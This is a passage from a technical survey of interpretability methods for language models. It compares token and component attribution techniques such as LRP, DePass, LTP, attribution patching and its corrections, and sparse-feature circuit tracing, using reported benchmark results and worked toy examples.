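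In tests that mask tokens in order of their scores, the new method improved on AttnLRP, but usually only slightly. On one measure, where higher is better, the score rose from 0.779 to 0.796 for a Llama 2 model trained to classify film reviews. For Llama 3-8B without extra training, it rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on predicting the next token. Position scores alone did nearly as well as AttnLRP on most tests and better on some, so they contain information about which tokens matter.

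However, the improvement depends on how the layers are combined. Without the step that keeps separate positive totals for each layer, the score in the film-review test fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. That step also discards negative amounts, so the final scores no longer add up to the target and don't show which words count against an answer.

### Splitting the vectors on the way forward

Instead of passing the target back, one can track each contribution forward. The simplest version, direct logit attribution, computes each component's direct term in the final logit:

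1. Run an ordinary forward pass and keep each component's output at the last position.
2. Divide it by the final normalization divisor and apply the learned scaling.
3. Take the dot product with the unembedding vector for the target, such as "Austin".

This method can score every head and neuron with hardly any extra computation, but it leaves out their indirect effects and assigns no credit to earlier tokens.

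ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues proposed in 2023, also attributes the logit to the input tokens. According to Arras and colleagues, it divides the logit among the attention and MLP blocks, then traces the attention blocks' contributions back through the layers to the tokens. It holds attention weights and normalization divisors constant. It does not trace the MLPs' contributions back to the tokens, so the scores for the tokens and the MLPs together add up to the logit. If an MLP at the last position of the Dallas prompt turned information about "Texas" into a higher logit for "Austin", ALTI-Logit would attribute the increase to the MLP and not to the word "Dallas". The method takes two forward passes and no backward pass.

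Arras and colleagues compared it with both kinds of LRP on 29,000 real sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. The target was the logit for the predicted form of the verb minus the logit for the other form. They checked how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
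| ALTI-Logit | not run | 87% | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| CP-LRP | 69% | 74% | 82% | 69% | 75% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Size of gradient | 78% | 59% | 58% | 28% | 28% |
| Input × Gradient | 29% | 26% | 32% | 37% | 38% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 28% | 24% | 24% |

ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama. The researchers cannot explain the reversal. Llama's gated MLPs, which GPT-2 lacks, could explain it, but AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on BERT, which has no gated MLPs either. ALTI-Logit's scores for Llama also put a lot of weight on the marker at the start of the text, which may lower the subject's rank.

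The comparison is more convincing because two of the five researchers also worked on AttnLRP, and they report clearly that it lost on GPT-2. Its weak point is that it assumes a model uses the subject to predict the verb. If a model relied on some other clue, a faithful method would score badly. The results are also mixed for CP-LRP. On BERT, it agrees better with leave-one-out, but AttnLRP is better at finding the grammatical subject, so the better method depends on the test even within one family of models.

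DecompX (2023), which did well on BERT in the film-review test described earlier, splits the vectors themselves into parts, one for each input token, and carries the parts forward. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, do this for left-to-right models, and they let the parts stand for heads, neurons or other latents as well as tokens. To score tokens, DePass works like this:

1. Run the model normally, and record its attention weights, normalization divisors and neuron activations.
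2. At each position, make a separate vector for every input token. At the start, the token's own vector is its embedding and the others are zero.
3. Pass the separate vectors through each attention block using the recorded weights and divisors.
4. At each MLP neuron, divide the recorded activation among the vectors, with more going to those that pushed the neuron's input higher.
5. After the last layer, take the dot product of each vector with the unembedding vector for the target.

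The separate vectors always add up to the model's real vector, so the scores add up exactly to the logit. For the prompt "The artist lives in Berlin, the capital of", with "Germany" as the target, "capital" scored 5.27 and "Berlin" 3.48.

Shares can add up exactly to the output without being sensible, as the fourth step shows. DePass sets the shares with a softmax, which gives every vector a share above zero. Suppose one vector adds 3 to a neuron's input and 99 others add nothing. The first vector gets only 17 per cent of the neuron's output, and the 99 that had no effect get the other 83 per cent. The ε-rule would give the first vector the whole output.

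In tests on Llama-2-13b, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by gradients or attention. The methods differed less when only the top tokens were kept, and attention did slightly better. Hong and colleagues did not include LRP in that comparison.

DePass can also explain a latent instead of the model's output. Hong and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful content from a model's internal vectors, then scored each prompt token by how far it pushed the vectors in the untruthful direction. In a test on factual questions, Llama-2-7b answered 57.5 per cent correctly when the prompt contained only the question and 10.2 per cent when it also contained false information. Masking the tokens that DePass identified raised accuracy to 43.1 per cent, compared with 25.7 per cent for an earlier method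 that classifies the vector at each token separately. DePass did better for all six models on this dataset, but on TruthfulQA the earlier method did better for both Qwen models.

All these forward methods for tracing credit to tokens hold attention weights fixed, so they miss a word's influence on those weights. In the National Digital Analytics Group example, a word probably influenced the answer mainly in this way.

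### Propagating the target vector backwards

Carrying a separate vector for every part takes a lot of compute when there are many parts. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a method, LTP, that works backward from the target word's unembedding vector, which is the direction in the final residual stream that raises the word's logit. At every point in the layers before it, LTP computes the direction that would raise the logit from there. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction at that point. LTP needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components.

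At each attention head, LTP combines a route through the values with routes through the queries and keys. At each gated MLP, it combines routes through the two versions of its input that the MLP multiplies together. The user can set the weight of each route. By default, the value route gets one half, the query and key routes get a quarter each, and the two MLP routes get one half each.

With those weights, LTP's formulas match AttnLRP's. Both split products equally, hold normalization divisors fixed, replace an activation function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input, and use the same softmax approximation. The two should give nearly identical scores, apart from details such as ε. The main tests of LTP don't include AttnLRP, so they add evidence about these shared rules on more recent models but don't show that LTP improves on AttnLRP.

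Those tests used Llama-3.1-8B. Jantsch and colleagues replaced token embeddings with zeros and combined two measurements: how much of the answer's probability remained when they kept only the top-ranked tokens, and how little remained when they removed those tokens. Higher totals are better.

| Method | Factual completions | Questions on a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
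| Last-layer attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Averaging the attention weights did almost as well as LTP on questions about a passage, perhaps because the answer is in one place and some heads attend directly to it. LTP's lead was largest on film reviews, where many words contribute to the verdict.

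LTP is faster than DePass, and the gap grows with the length of the text. On the factual completions, which are short, LTP took 5 seconds and DePass took 15. On the passages, LTP took 129 seconds and DePass took about an hour and a half, with similar peak memory.

LTP's scores do not add up to the logit, mainly because its softmax approximation loses relevance. Jantsch and colleagues put the loss at about 2.3 per cent per layer, which compounds over 32 layers. At the input, the normalized gap between the scores' total and the logit averaged 0.73, compared with 1.01 for Input × Gradient. If a gap of 1 means an error as large as the logit, most of the logit is unaccounted for, so the scores are more useful for ranking tokens than for measuring how much of the answer each token explains.

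The best weights differed between input tokens and latents (attention heads and neurons). Rankings of input tokens were most faithful when 50 to 70 per cent of the weight went to the routes that carry content (the values and the ungated half of the MLP). For latents, the best figure was about 20 per cent, with the rest going to the queries, keys and gates. The default of one half is a compromise between the two. These results come from one dataset of factual completions, but they suggest that no single rule for dividing a product is best for scoring both tokens and latents in one pass.

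When Jantsch and colleagues ranked heads and neurons in the same model, LTP scored 123.5 on factual completions, and the next best method scored 92.8. The score can exceed 100 because keeping only the top components removes those that worked against the answer. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, LTP scored 86.9, while a much simpler method, ranking attention heads by the size of their activations, scored 92.9. One cause is that LTP explains a single logit rather than a logit difference, so it misses components that help the right name by lowering the logit of the wrong one.

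As a check, they measured the exact effect of replacing the output of each of the model's 1,024 heads on 200 of those sentences. LTP's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured effects, and 14 of its top 20 heads were also in the top 20 by measured effect. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. Among the other heads, the rank correlation was 0.905, and LTP always got the sign of the effect right.

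## Patching internal activations, and estimating the result cheaply

Jantsch and colleagues checked their scores for attention heads by replacing each head's output and rerunning the model. This kind of test is called activation patching. It replaces one latent with its value from another run and measures the change in the target. Like leave-one-out, it takes one forward pass for each part tested. Other methods use less compute by estimating the same effects for every latent at once, and much of the recent research on them is about how large their errors are and how to reduce them.

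### Activation patching

A model should continue "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A suitable counterfactual prompt makes Mary the giver, so that the answer becomes "John". The target is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". To test one attention head:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the target.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and store the head's output.
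3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the stored one. All later layers recompute their activations as usual.
4. Subtract the original target from the new one.

Suppose the target is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the counterfactual. If the patched run gives 1.8, the head's effect is 1.8 − 3 = −1.2, a fifth of the difference between the two prompts.

The first two runs can be reused for every latent, but each latent needs its own third run. Testing all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B therefore takes 1,026 forward passes, and testing its neuron activations takes millions, even on a short prompt. Kramár and colleagues add that researchers usually want a latent's average effect over many pairs of prompts, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of pairs.

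Patching also works in the other direction, by putting a value from the original run into the counterfactual run. The two directions can give different results when latents are redundant. Suppose two heads both supply the name "Mary", and either is enough. Overwriting one head in the original run changes nothing, because the other still supplies the name. Restoring that same head in the counterfactual run brings back the right answer, so it has a large effect.

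### Attribution patching

Let M(a) be the target as a function of one latent, with everything else about the prompt unchanged. The latent's value is a on the original prompt and a′ on the counterfactual. Activation patching measures M(a′) − M(a). Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces this difference with the first term of its Taylor expansion:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

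If the latent is a vector, such as a head's output, the dot stands for a dot product. One forward pass gives the value of a for every latent in the network, and a second gives a′. One backward pass from the target on the original prompt gives all the gradients. These three passes are enough to score every head, neuron and residual-stream vector.

If a′ is zero, the estimate is the Input × Gradient score with its sign reversed. Attribution patching is therefore the same approximation with a more realistic baseline, and it has the same problems with saturation and noise. The estimate accounts for every path from the latent to the target, because the gradient includes them all.

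Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a first filter. They sort the latents by the size of the estimate, then measure the effects of the top ones by patching them. Patching a latent takes one forward pass and reveals whether its estimate was too high. An estimate that is far too low is a bigger problem, because the latent sits near the bottom of the list with millions of others and nobody tests it.

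### How a large shift causes errors

Suppose the target is M(a) = a³, where a is the value of a latent. The latent is a = 1 on the original prompt and a′ = 2 on the counterfactual, a shift of 1. The gradient is 3a², and the second derivative, the rate at which the gradient changes, is 6a.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 2³ − 1³ | 7 |
| First-order estimate | 3 × 1 | 3 |
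| Second-order estimate | 3 × 1 + ½ × 6 × 1² | 6 |
| Second-order estimate in two steps | (1.5 + 0.75) + (3.375 + 1.125) | 6.75 |

The first-order estimate is less than half the true effect because the curve gets steeper between 1 and 2. The second-order estimate accounts for some of this steepening. The two-step version moves the latent halfway, to 1.5, and computes a new gradient and second derivative there, so each estimate covers only half the distance. If the curve flattened instead, the first-order estimate would be too high.

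### Saturation and cancellation

*AtP\**, a method developed by Kramár and colleagues, corrects two common causes of estimates that are far too low. One is the softmax saturation described earlier. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first has a raw score 7 higher than the second, which gives it a weight of 0.999. Replacing the first position's key with the one from the counterfactual prompt lowers its raw score to 2 below the second's, and its weight falls to 0.12. The weight changes by −0.88, but the gradient at the original value predicts a change of only −0.008.

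AtP\* calculates the new attention weights directly from the replaced query or key, and uses gradients only for the later steps. In the example, it would multiply the true change in the attention weight, −0.88, by the gradient of the target with respect to that weight. A simple version would be slow for keys, because changing a key affects the attention of every later position. Kramár and colleagues rearranged the calculation so that correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

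The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects, as in the earlier example where a head adds 2 and a later MLP subtracts 1.8, leaving 0.2. If the gradient puts the indirect effect at −2 instead, the estimated total is zero. A technique called GradDrop breaks up the cancellation:

1. For each of the model's *L* layers in turn, set the gradient through that layer's output to zero and compute a new estimate for every latent.
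2. Take the absolute values of the *L* estimates for each latent, add them up, and divide by *L* − 1.

Blocking the layer that contains the later MLP leaves only the direct effect, 2. In a model with 32 layers, the other 31 estimates are zero, so the head's score is 2/31, or about 0.06. This is still below the true effect, but it can be enough to distinguish the head from the many latents with scores near zero. The method needs *L* more backward passes, or the equivalent of about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results.

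Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One pair of prompts asked which country Barcelona or Beijing is in, and another resembled the sentence about Mary and John. They counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify the latents with the largest effects. Ordinary attribution patching did better than patching latents in random order, in random subsets or in blocks, and AtP\* found important latents that ordinary attribution patching missed.

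For attention latents in the 12-billion-parameter model, correcting queries and keys produced most of the improvement on the Barcelona prompt. GradDrop mainly helped with a few neurons. It helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on another. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated pieces of text, so it doesn't depend on carefully matched prompts.

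Another statistical check tests for important latents that are still missing by patching many random subsets of latents. For each latent, it compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. These differences give an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any latent outside the top 1,024. The check assumes that the effects of latents roughly add up, so strong interactions could make the limit unreliable.

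### Connections between components, and averaging along a path

Patching a head measures its total effect without showing which later components it works through. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) instead applies attribution patching to the connections between components, called edges. An edge is the part of a later component's input that comes from one earlier component. Its score is the change in the earlier component's output multiplied by the gradient at the later component's input. Scoring every edge takes the same two forward passes and one backward pass. Keeping only the highest-scoring edges leaves a circuit, a small part of the network that may be responsible for the behaviour.

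Syed and colleagues compared this method, edge attribution patching, with ACDC, an automated search that patches edges one at a time. They checked how well each recovered circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. Edge attribution patching did best on two of the three tasks, and ACDC did best on the third.

Edge attribution patching did this well even though its estimates were inaccurate. On a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the exact effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. For the edge with the largest estimate, the target levelled off as the researchers gradually moved the activation towards its counterfactual value, so the initial slope overestimated the effect. Rough estimates can evidently be good enough for discarding most of the network. Running ACDC on the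 remaining edges gave better results than edge attribution patching alone.

The method also fails completely when the target is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common choice that measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those on the original prompt. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum on the original prompt. Its slope there is zero, which makes every estimate zero. Syed and colleagues used targets such as the logit difference instead.

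Averaging gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does for inputs, helps when the gradient changes between the two prompts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, distinguish two ways of doing this for internal activations. The per-head version moves one head's output gradually towards its counterfactual value, while the other heads' outputs change only as they would in activation patching. With enough points along the path, it reproduces the exact effect of patching that head, but each head requires its own set of passes. The all-at-once version, EAP-IG, moves all the activations together. With ten points, it takes ten forward and ten backward passes, regardless of how many heads or edges the model has.

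Moving everything together changes the question as well as the cost. In the toy model, y = x1 · x2 + x3 = 7, suppose all three quantities are zero on the counterfactual prompt:

| Method | Effect of x1 | Effect of x2 | Effect of x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | −6 | −6 | −1 | −13 |
| Integrated Gradients, one part at a time | −6 | −6 | −1 | −13 |
| Integrated Gradients, all at once | −3 | −3 | −1 | −7 |

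The all-at-once scores add up to the true difference between the prompts, but they don't predict the effect of changing x1 alone. Scoring EAP-IG by its agreement with activation patching would therefore penalise it for dividing up the joint effect.

### LRP coefficients in place of gradients

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in the attribution patching formula with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It needs no more passes than attribution patching. It uses the LRP rules already described for normalization, activation functions and gated MLPs, but leaves the attention calculation unchanged, so softmax saturation could still affect the scores.

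They tested the method on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John, with the names swapped in the second prompt and a logit difference as the target. They patched the residual stream, the outputs of attention blocks and the outputs of MLPs, and measured the correlation between the exact effects and each set of estimates. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching first, then for RelP:

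| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.006 → 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP improved most on attribution patching for the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from almost zero to almost perfect. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP was still better than attribution patching, but its correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62. It was slightly worse than attribution patching for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small.

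Attribution patching often does worst on the residual stream. Nanda suggests this is because patching the whole stream makes a large change, which passes straight into a normalization step. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeat this explanation. Nanda also found gradients unreliable for the first MLP in GPT-2 Small, a layer that works like an extension of the token embeddings.

An LRP coefficient is not guaranteed to match activation patching. For M(a) = a³ at a = 1, LRP's rule for activation functions gives the coefficient M(a)/a = 1. If a shifts to 0, LRP correctly predicts a change of −1, while the gradient predicts −3. If a shifts to 2, the true change is 7, and LRP's prediction of 1 is further off than the gradient's 3. The ratio M(a)/a is the average slope between zero and the current value, which may differ from the average slope between the current value and a counterfactual one. RelP's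 good results are evidence about these models on this task, and the correlations measure only whether its scores rise and fall with the exact effects, not whether the scores are the right size.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang take the more direct route of adding the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a shift δ = a′ − a, the corrected estimate is

estimated effect = δ · ∂M/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ

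Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the target with respect to the entries of the latent. For a latent with 4,096 entries, H has about 17 million numbers, but the software doesn't need to compute them. It first computes the gradient and keeps a record of the computation. It then takes the dot product of the gradient with δ and runs another backward pass from that number. The result is Hδ, and its dot product with δ gives the term in the formula. In the cubic example, the second backward pass gives 6, and adding half of that raises the estimate from 3 to 6.

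For larger shifts, the method divides the shift into *K* steps and repeats the calculation for each. In theory, the upper bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/*K*². In the cubic example, the error itself scales exactly this way, with an error of 1 for one step, 0.25 for two and 0.04 for five.

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the shift. In three model families, the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors of more than 750 per cent, far larger than those without correction.

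They tested the method on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the indirect-object task, the counterfactual swapped the names, as in the example about Mary and John. In factual completions, it replaced one token with a random one. The target was the log-probability of the right next token. For each prompt, they took the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, averaged the absolute errors of their estimates, and divided by the range of the exact effects. The results, in per cent, include the per-head version of Integrated Gradients with ten points:

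| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |
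| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | not run |

With five steps, the correction removed 82 per cent of the error on the indirect-object task in Llama-3.1-8B. On factual completions in the same model, it removed less than 10 per cent, so the estimates for the most important heads were still off by about half the full range.

On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error. A second-order estimate can increase the error when the shift is large and the curve bends sharply. For example, M(a) = 1 − e⁻ᵃ rises from 0 and levels off at 1. When a shifts from 0 to 4, the true change in M is 0.98 and the first-order estimate is 4. The second-order term is −8, so the corrected estimate is −4, which is further from the truth and has the wrong sign. Taking several steps brought the error on Pythia-410M slightly below that of attribution patching.

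Per-head Integrated Gradients should converge on the exact effect as the number of points grows, but on Pythia-410M its error was 17.3 per cent with 10 points and 18.5 per cent with 35. Something other than the size of the steps, perhaps numerical error, seems to account for the remaining error.

### Which estimates to correct

The size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate gives a reliability score:

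reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |first-order estimate|)

A score near zero means the correction would hardly change the estimate, and a score of 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate. In the cubic example, the score is 3/3 = 1.

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which detects repeated names, shows how this can help. Its effect on the indirect-object task is 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174, which ranked the head 27th. The second-order estimate was 0.404, which raised it to 12th. The reliability score was 1.32, above the 0.3 threshold that Zhang and Wang suggest for flagging an estimate. Across heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

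On GPT-2's indirect-object task, correcting only the components with reliability scores of at least 0.1 kept 97 per cent of the improvement from correcting them all, with 28 per cent of the computation. This saving is of limited use because the score contains the same δᵀHδ term as the correction, so once a component's score has been computed, correcting its estimate takes only one addition. The score is more useful for choosing which components to patch exactly or to correct in several steps.

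For MLP neurons, measuring just after the activation function instead of just before it reduces the error of attribution patching more than the second-order correction does. Patching a neuron has the same effect at either point, but the estimates differ because the later one doesn't have to approximate the activation function with a gradient. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2 per cent before the activation function and 4.3 per cent after it. The second-order correction lowered the first figure to 11.7 per cent and barely changed the second. Kramár and colleagues also used the later point, for the same reason.

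Zhang and Wang also tested GIM, which changes the backward pass through the softmax. When a head gives one position less attention, the softmax gives the others more. If the others hold similar information, the output hardly changes, so the gradient for each position is small. GIM removes the term that causes this. Its estimates for the top five heads were significantly worse than attribution patching's on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, with an error of 30.56 per cent on the indirect-object task in Llama-3.1-8B. In a smaller comparison of all the heads in Pythia-410M, the error was 4.4 per cent for attribution patching, 2.9 for AtP\*, 2.6 for GIM and 1.0 for the second-order correction.

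GIM is designed to find edges that together form a faithful circuit, and these results don't show that it fails to do so. A token has a small effect when patched alone if another token can replace it, so a method that gives it credit will disagree with activation patching.

### Cost per head and cost for all heads

Zhang and Wang call Integrated Gradients infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more because it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. This figure applies only to the per-head version, which needs 10,240 forward and 10,240 backward passes per prompt (10 points for each of 1,024 heads). Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) needs 10 of each. On GPT-2, Zhang and Wang timed EAP-IG at 4.9 seconds for 32,491 edges and 100 examples, compared with 1.6 seconds for standard edge attribution patching.

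Exact activation patching of all 1,024 heads takes two initial forward passes and then one per head. The per-head version of Integrated Gradients therefore takes more than ten times as much compute as the measurement it approximates, so it is useful only as a point of comparison.

The second-order correction has a similar problem. Correcting one head in isolation takes a second backward pass for that head alone, which uses at least about as much compute as patching it exactly. Five steps take five forward passes and ten backward passes for each head. By that count, estimating the effect would take more compute than measuring it directly.

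Zhang and Wang also describe a shared calculation that corrects every component with the same two backward passes. They report that it takes 2.2 seconds per prompt for Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching. But when all the components share one Hessian-vector product, the result for each head also includes its interactions with every other head. In the toy model, the shared correction changes the effects of x1 and x2 from −6 each, which already matched activation patching, to −3 each, which are the all-at-once scores. The shared correction takes little compute, but it estimates isolated effects well only if interactions between components are small.

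### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

A later method accepts that exact patching is affordable for a small sample and uses the sample to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, call it Guided-AP. For a single prompt, it works on one MLP layer at a time:

1. Estimate the effects of all the neurons with attribution patching.
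2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw the same number at random from each group.
3. Patch these neurons exactly, and find the median error of their estimates.
4. Add the median error to the estimates of all the neurons not yet measured.
5. Spend the rest of the budget on exact measurements of the neurons with the largest estimates.

Suppose the estimates for five sampled neurons are too low by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40. The method adds the median error, 0.02, to the estimate for every neuron whose effect wasn't measured. The mean error, 0.096, would be too large a correction for most neurons because the 0.40 error raises it so much. The method can work only if most errors have the same sign, which was common in the layers tested.

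Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP, using 256 exact measurements per layer, with a method that spent the same running time exactly measuring the neurons with the largest estimated effects. Guided-AP's average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. It was 11 to 24 per cent lower on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18 per cent lower on Qwen3-32B. The tasks were indirect object identification, factual completion and subject-verb agreement.

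The sample has to be representative. Using the errors of the largest estimates to correct the rest increased the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it for Gemma on the indirect-object task. Guided-AP also had lower error than the second-order correction and one-neuron-at-a-time Integrated Gradients in the settings tested. Two of the three researchers had developed the second-order correction, which makes this comparison more convincing.

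The time Guided-AP saves depends on the accuracy required. On Gemma's indirect-object task, bringing the total error below 1 per cent of the total effect took 16.4 seconds per layer with exact measurements alone and 2.1 seconds with Guided-AP. For subject–verb agreement, 32 exact measurements were enough and took 0.4 seconds, so Guided-AP offered no saving. On factual completions, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2 per cent.

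Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The improvement is mainly in the thousands of estimates that nobody checks by direct measurement, so it matters more for adding up effects or comparing layers than for finding a few neurons to study.

Attribution patching can also make similar errors across prompts. If it underestimates a head's effect by about 0.1 on several prompts of one kind, it will probably do so on the next. Zhang and colleagues measured some heads' effects exactly on a set of calibration prompts, recorded each head's average error, and added it to the head's average estimate on new prompts. For factual completions, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79 per cent in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with no exact measurements on the new prompts. Using the calibration measurements directly as the heads' average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much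 error as using them for correction.

The same procedure increased the error by 52 per cent on indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers suspect selection bias, because they chose which heads to measure on each calibration prompt by the size of the estimate. A head's recorded errors therefore came mostly from prompts where its estimate was unusually large, and its errors on other prompts could be smaller or have the opposite sign.

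Past errors can also help decide which heads to measure on each new prompt, but the results were mixed. With 16 measurements per prompt, choosing heads this way reduced the error on indirect objects by 12 per cent in Qwen3-8B but increased it by 29 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with measuring the heads with the largest estimates using the same total compute. Calibration takes many exact measurements, so it saves compute only in long studies. Where it helped, Zhang and colleagues project that the savings would offset the compute used for calibration after 500 to 2,700 prompts for correcting averages, and after 1,900 to 24,000 for choosing what to measure.

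## Attributing to learned features and drawing the graph between them

Once patching has identified an important neuron, researchers look at the texts that activate it most to find out what it does. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. If a polysemantic neuron scores highly on the Dallas prompt, we can't tell whether the model was using it for Texas or for something else.

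The usual remedy is to train a second network that expresses the activations in terms of features, and then attribute the output to those features instead.

### From neurons to features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation vector from a large dictionary of learned directions, using only a few of them at a time:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + ε

Each d is a fixed direction, each f measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The error term ε is the part of the vector that the features and constant don't reproduce. If the real vector is (6, 2) and the features and constant add up to (5, 2), the error term is (1, 0). Training reduces the error and penalises active features, so most f values are zero on any given token. Attribution methods can score the error term like any other part, which gives some idea of how much the features miss.

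A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse dictionary as an SAE, but to approximate an MLP's computation rather than to describe what a vector contains. It reads the MLP's input and predicts its output. Ameisen and colleagues prefer transcoders for drawing graphs because the features replace the MLP's nonlinear calculation, so they don't need to trace effects through its neurons.

"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest version for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token.

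### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, combined SAEs with the fast estimates from the previous section:

1. Train SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs.
2. Run the model on a prompt and write each activation as a sum of features and an error term.
3. Estimate the effect of every feature and error term on the target, using attribution patching or the more accurate version that averages gradients along a path.
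4. Drop everything below a threshold, then use gradients again to estimate the connections among the features that remain.

A person can usually interpret the parts of the resulting circuit, which makes the circuit useful for editing a model. In a technique called SHIFT, a person looks through the features a classifier uses and switches off the irrelevant ones, such as gender in a classifier meant to identify people's professions. Marks and colleagues found that this made a classifier generalise better. Attention heads and neurons are less suitable because each one mixes several functions, so switching one off would remove useful functions too.

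The effects in these circuits are still approximations because the gradients pass through the model's nonlinear parts. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* describes a way to avoid this for the MLPs and for the information that attention heads move. Inserting both SAEs and transcoders into GPT-2 Small makes those parts of the calculation strictly linear, so their effects need no approximation.

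### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues also make the calculation linear. Their method, which produced the "Texas" and "say Austin" features in the Dallas example, draws a graph for one prompt at a time:

1. **Build a replacement model.** Substitute the cross-layer transcoder for the model's MLPs, and leave the attention blocks as they are.
2. **Match it to the prompt.** Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, and fix the attention weights and normalization divisors at the values they had in the original model.
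3. **Compute the edges.** For each active feature, run a backward pass from its input, treating every nonlinear part as a constant. This gives the effect on that feature of all earlier features, error terms and token embeddings.
4. **Prune.** Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
5. **Interpret and test.** Label the remaining features, group similar ones together, and change them in the original model to see whether the effects match the graph.

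The second step is necessary because the replacement model is not accurate enough by itself. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. With the error terms added, the two models give exactly the same output on the chosen prompt.

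The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge = a(s) × w(s→t)

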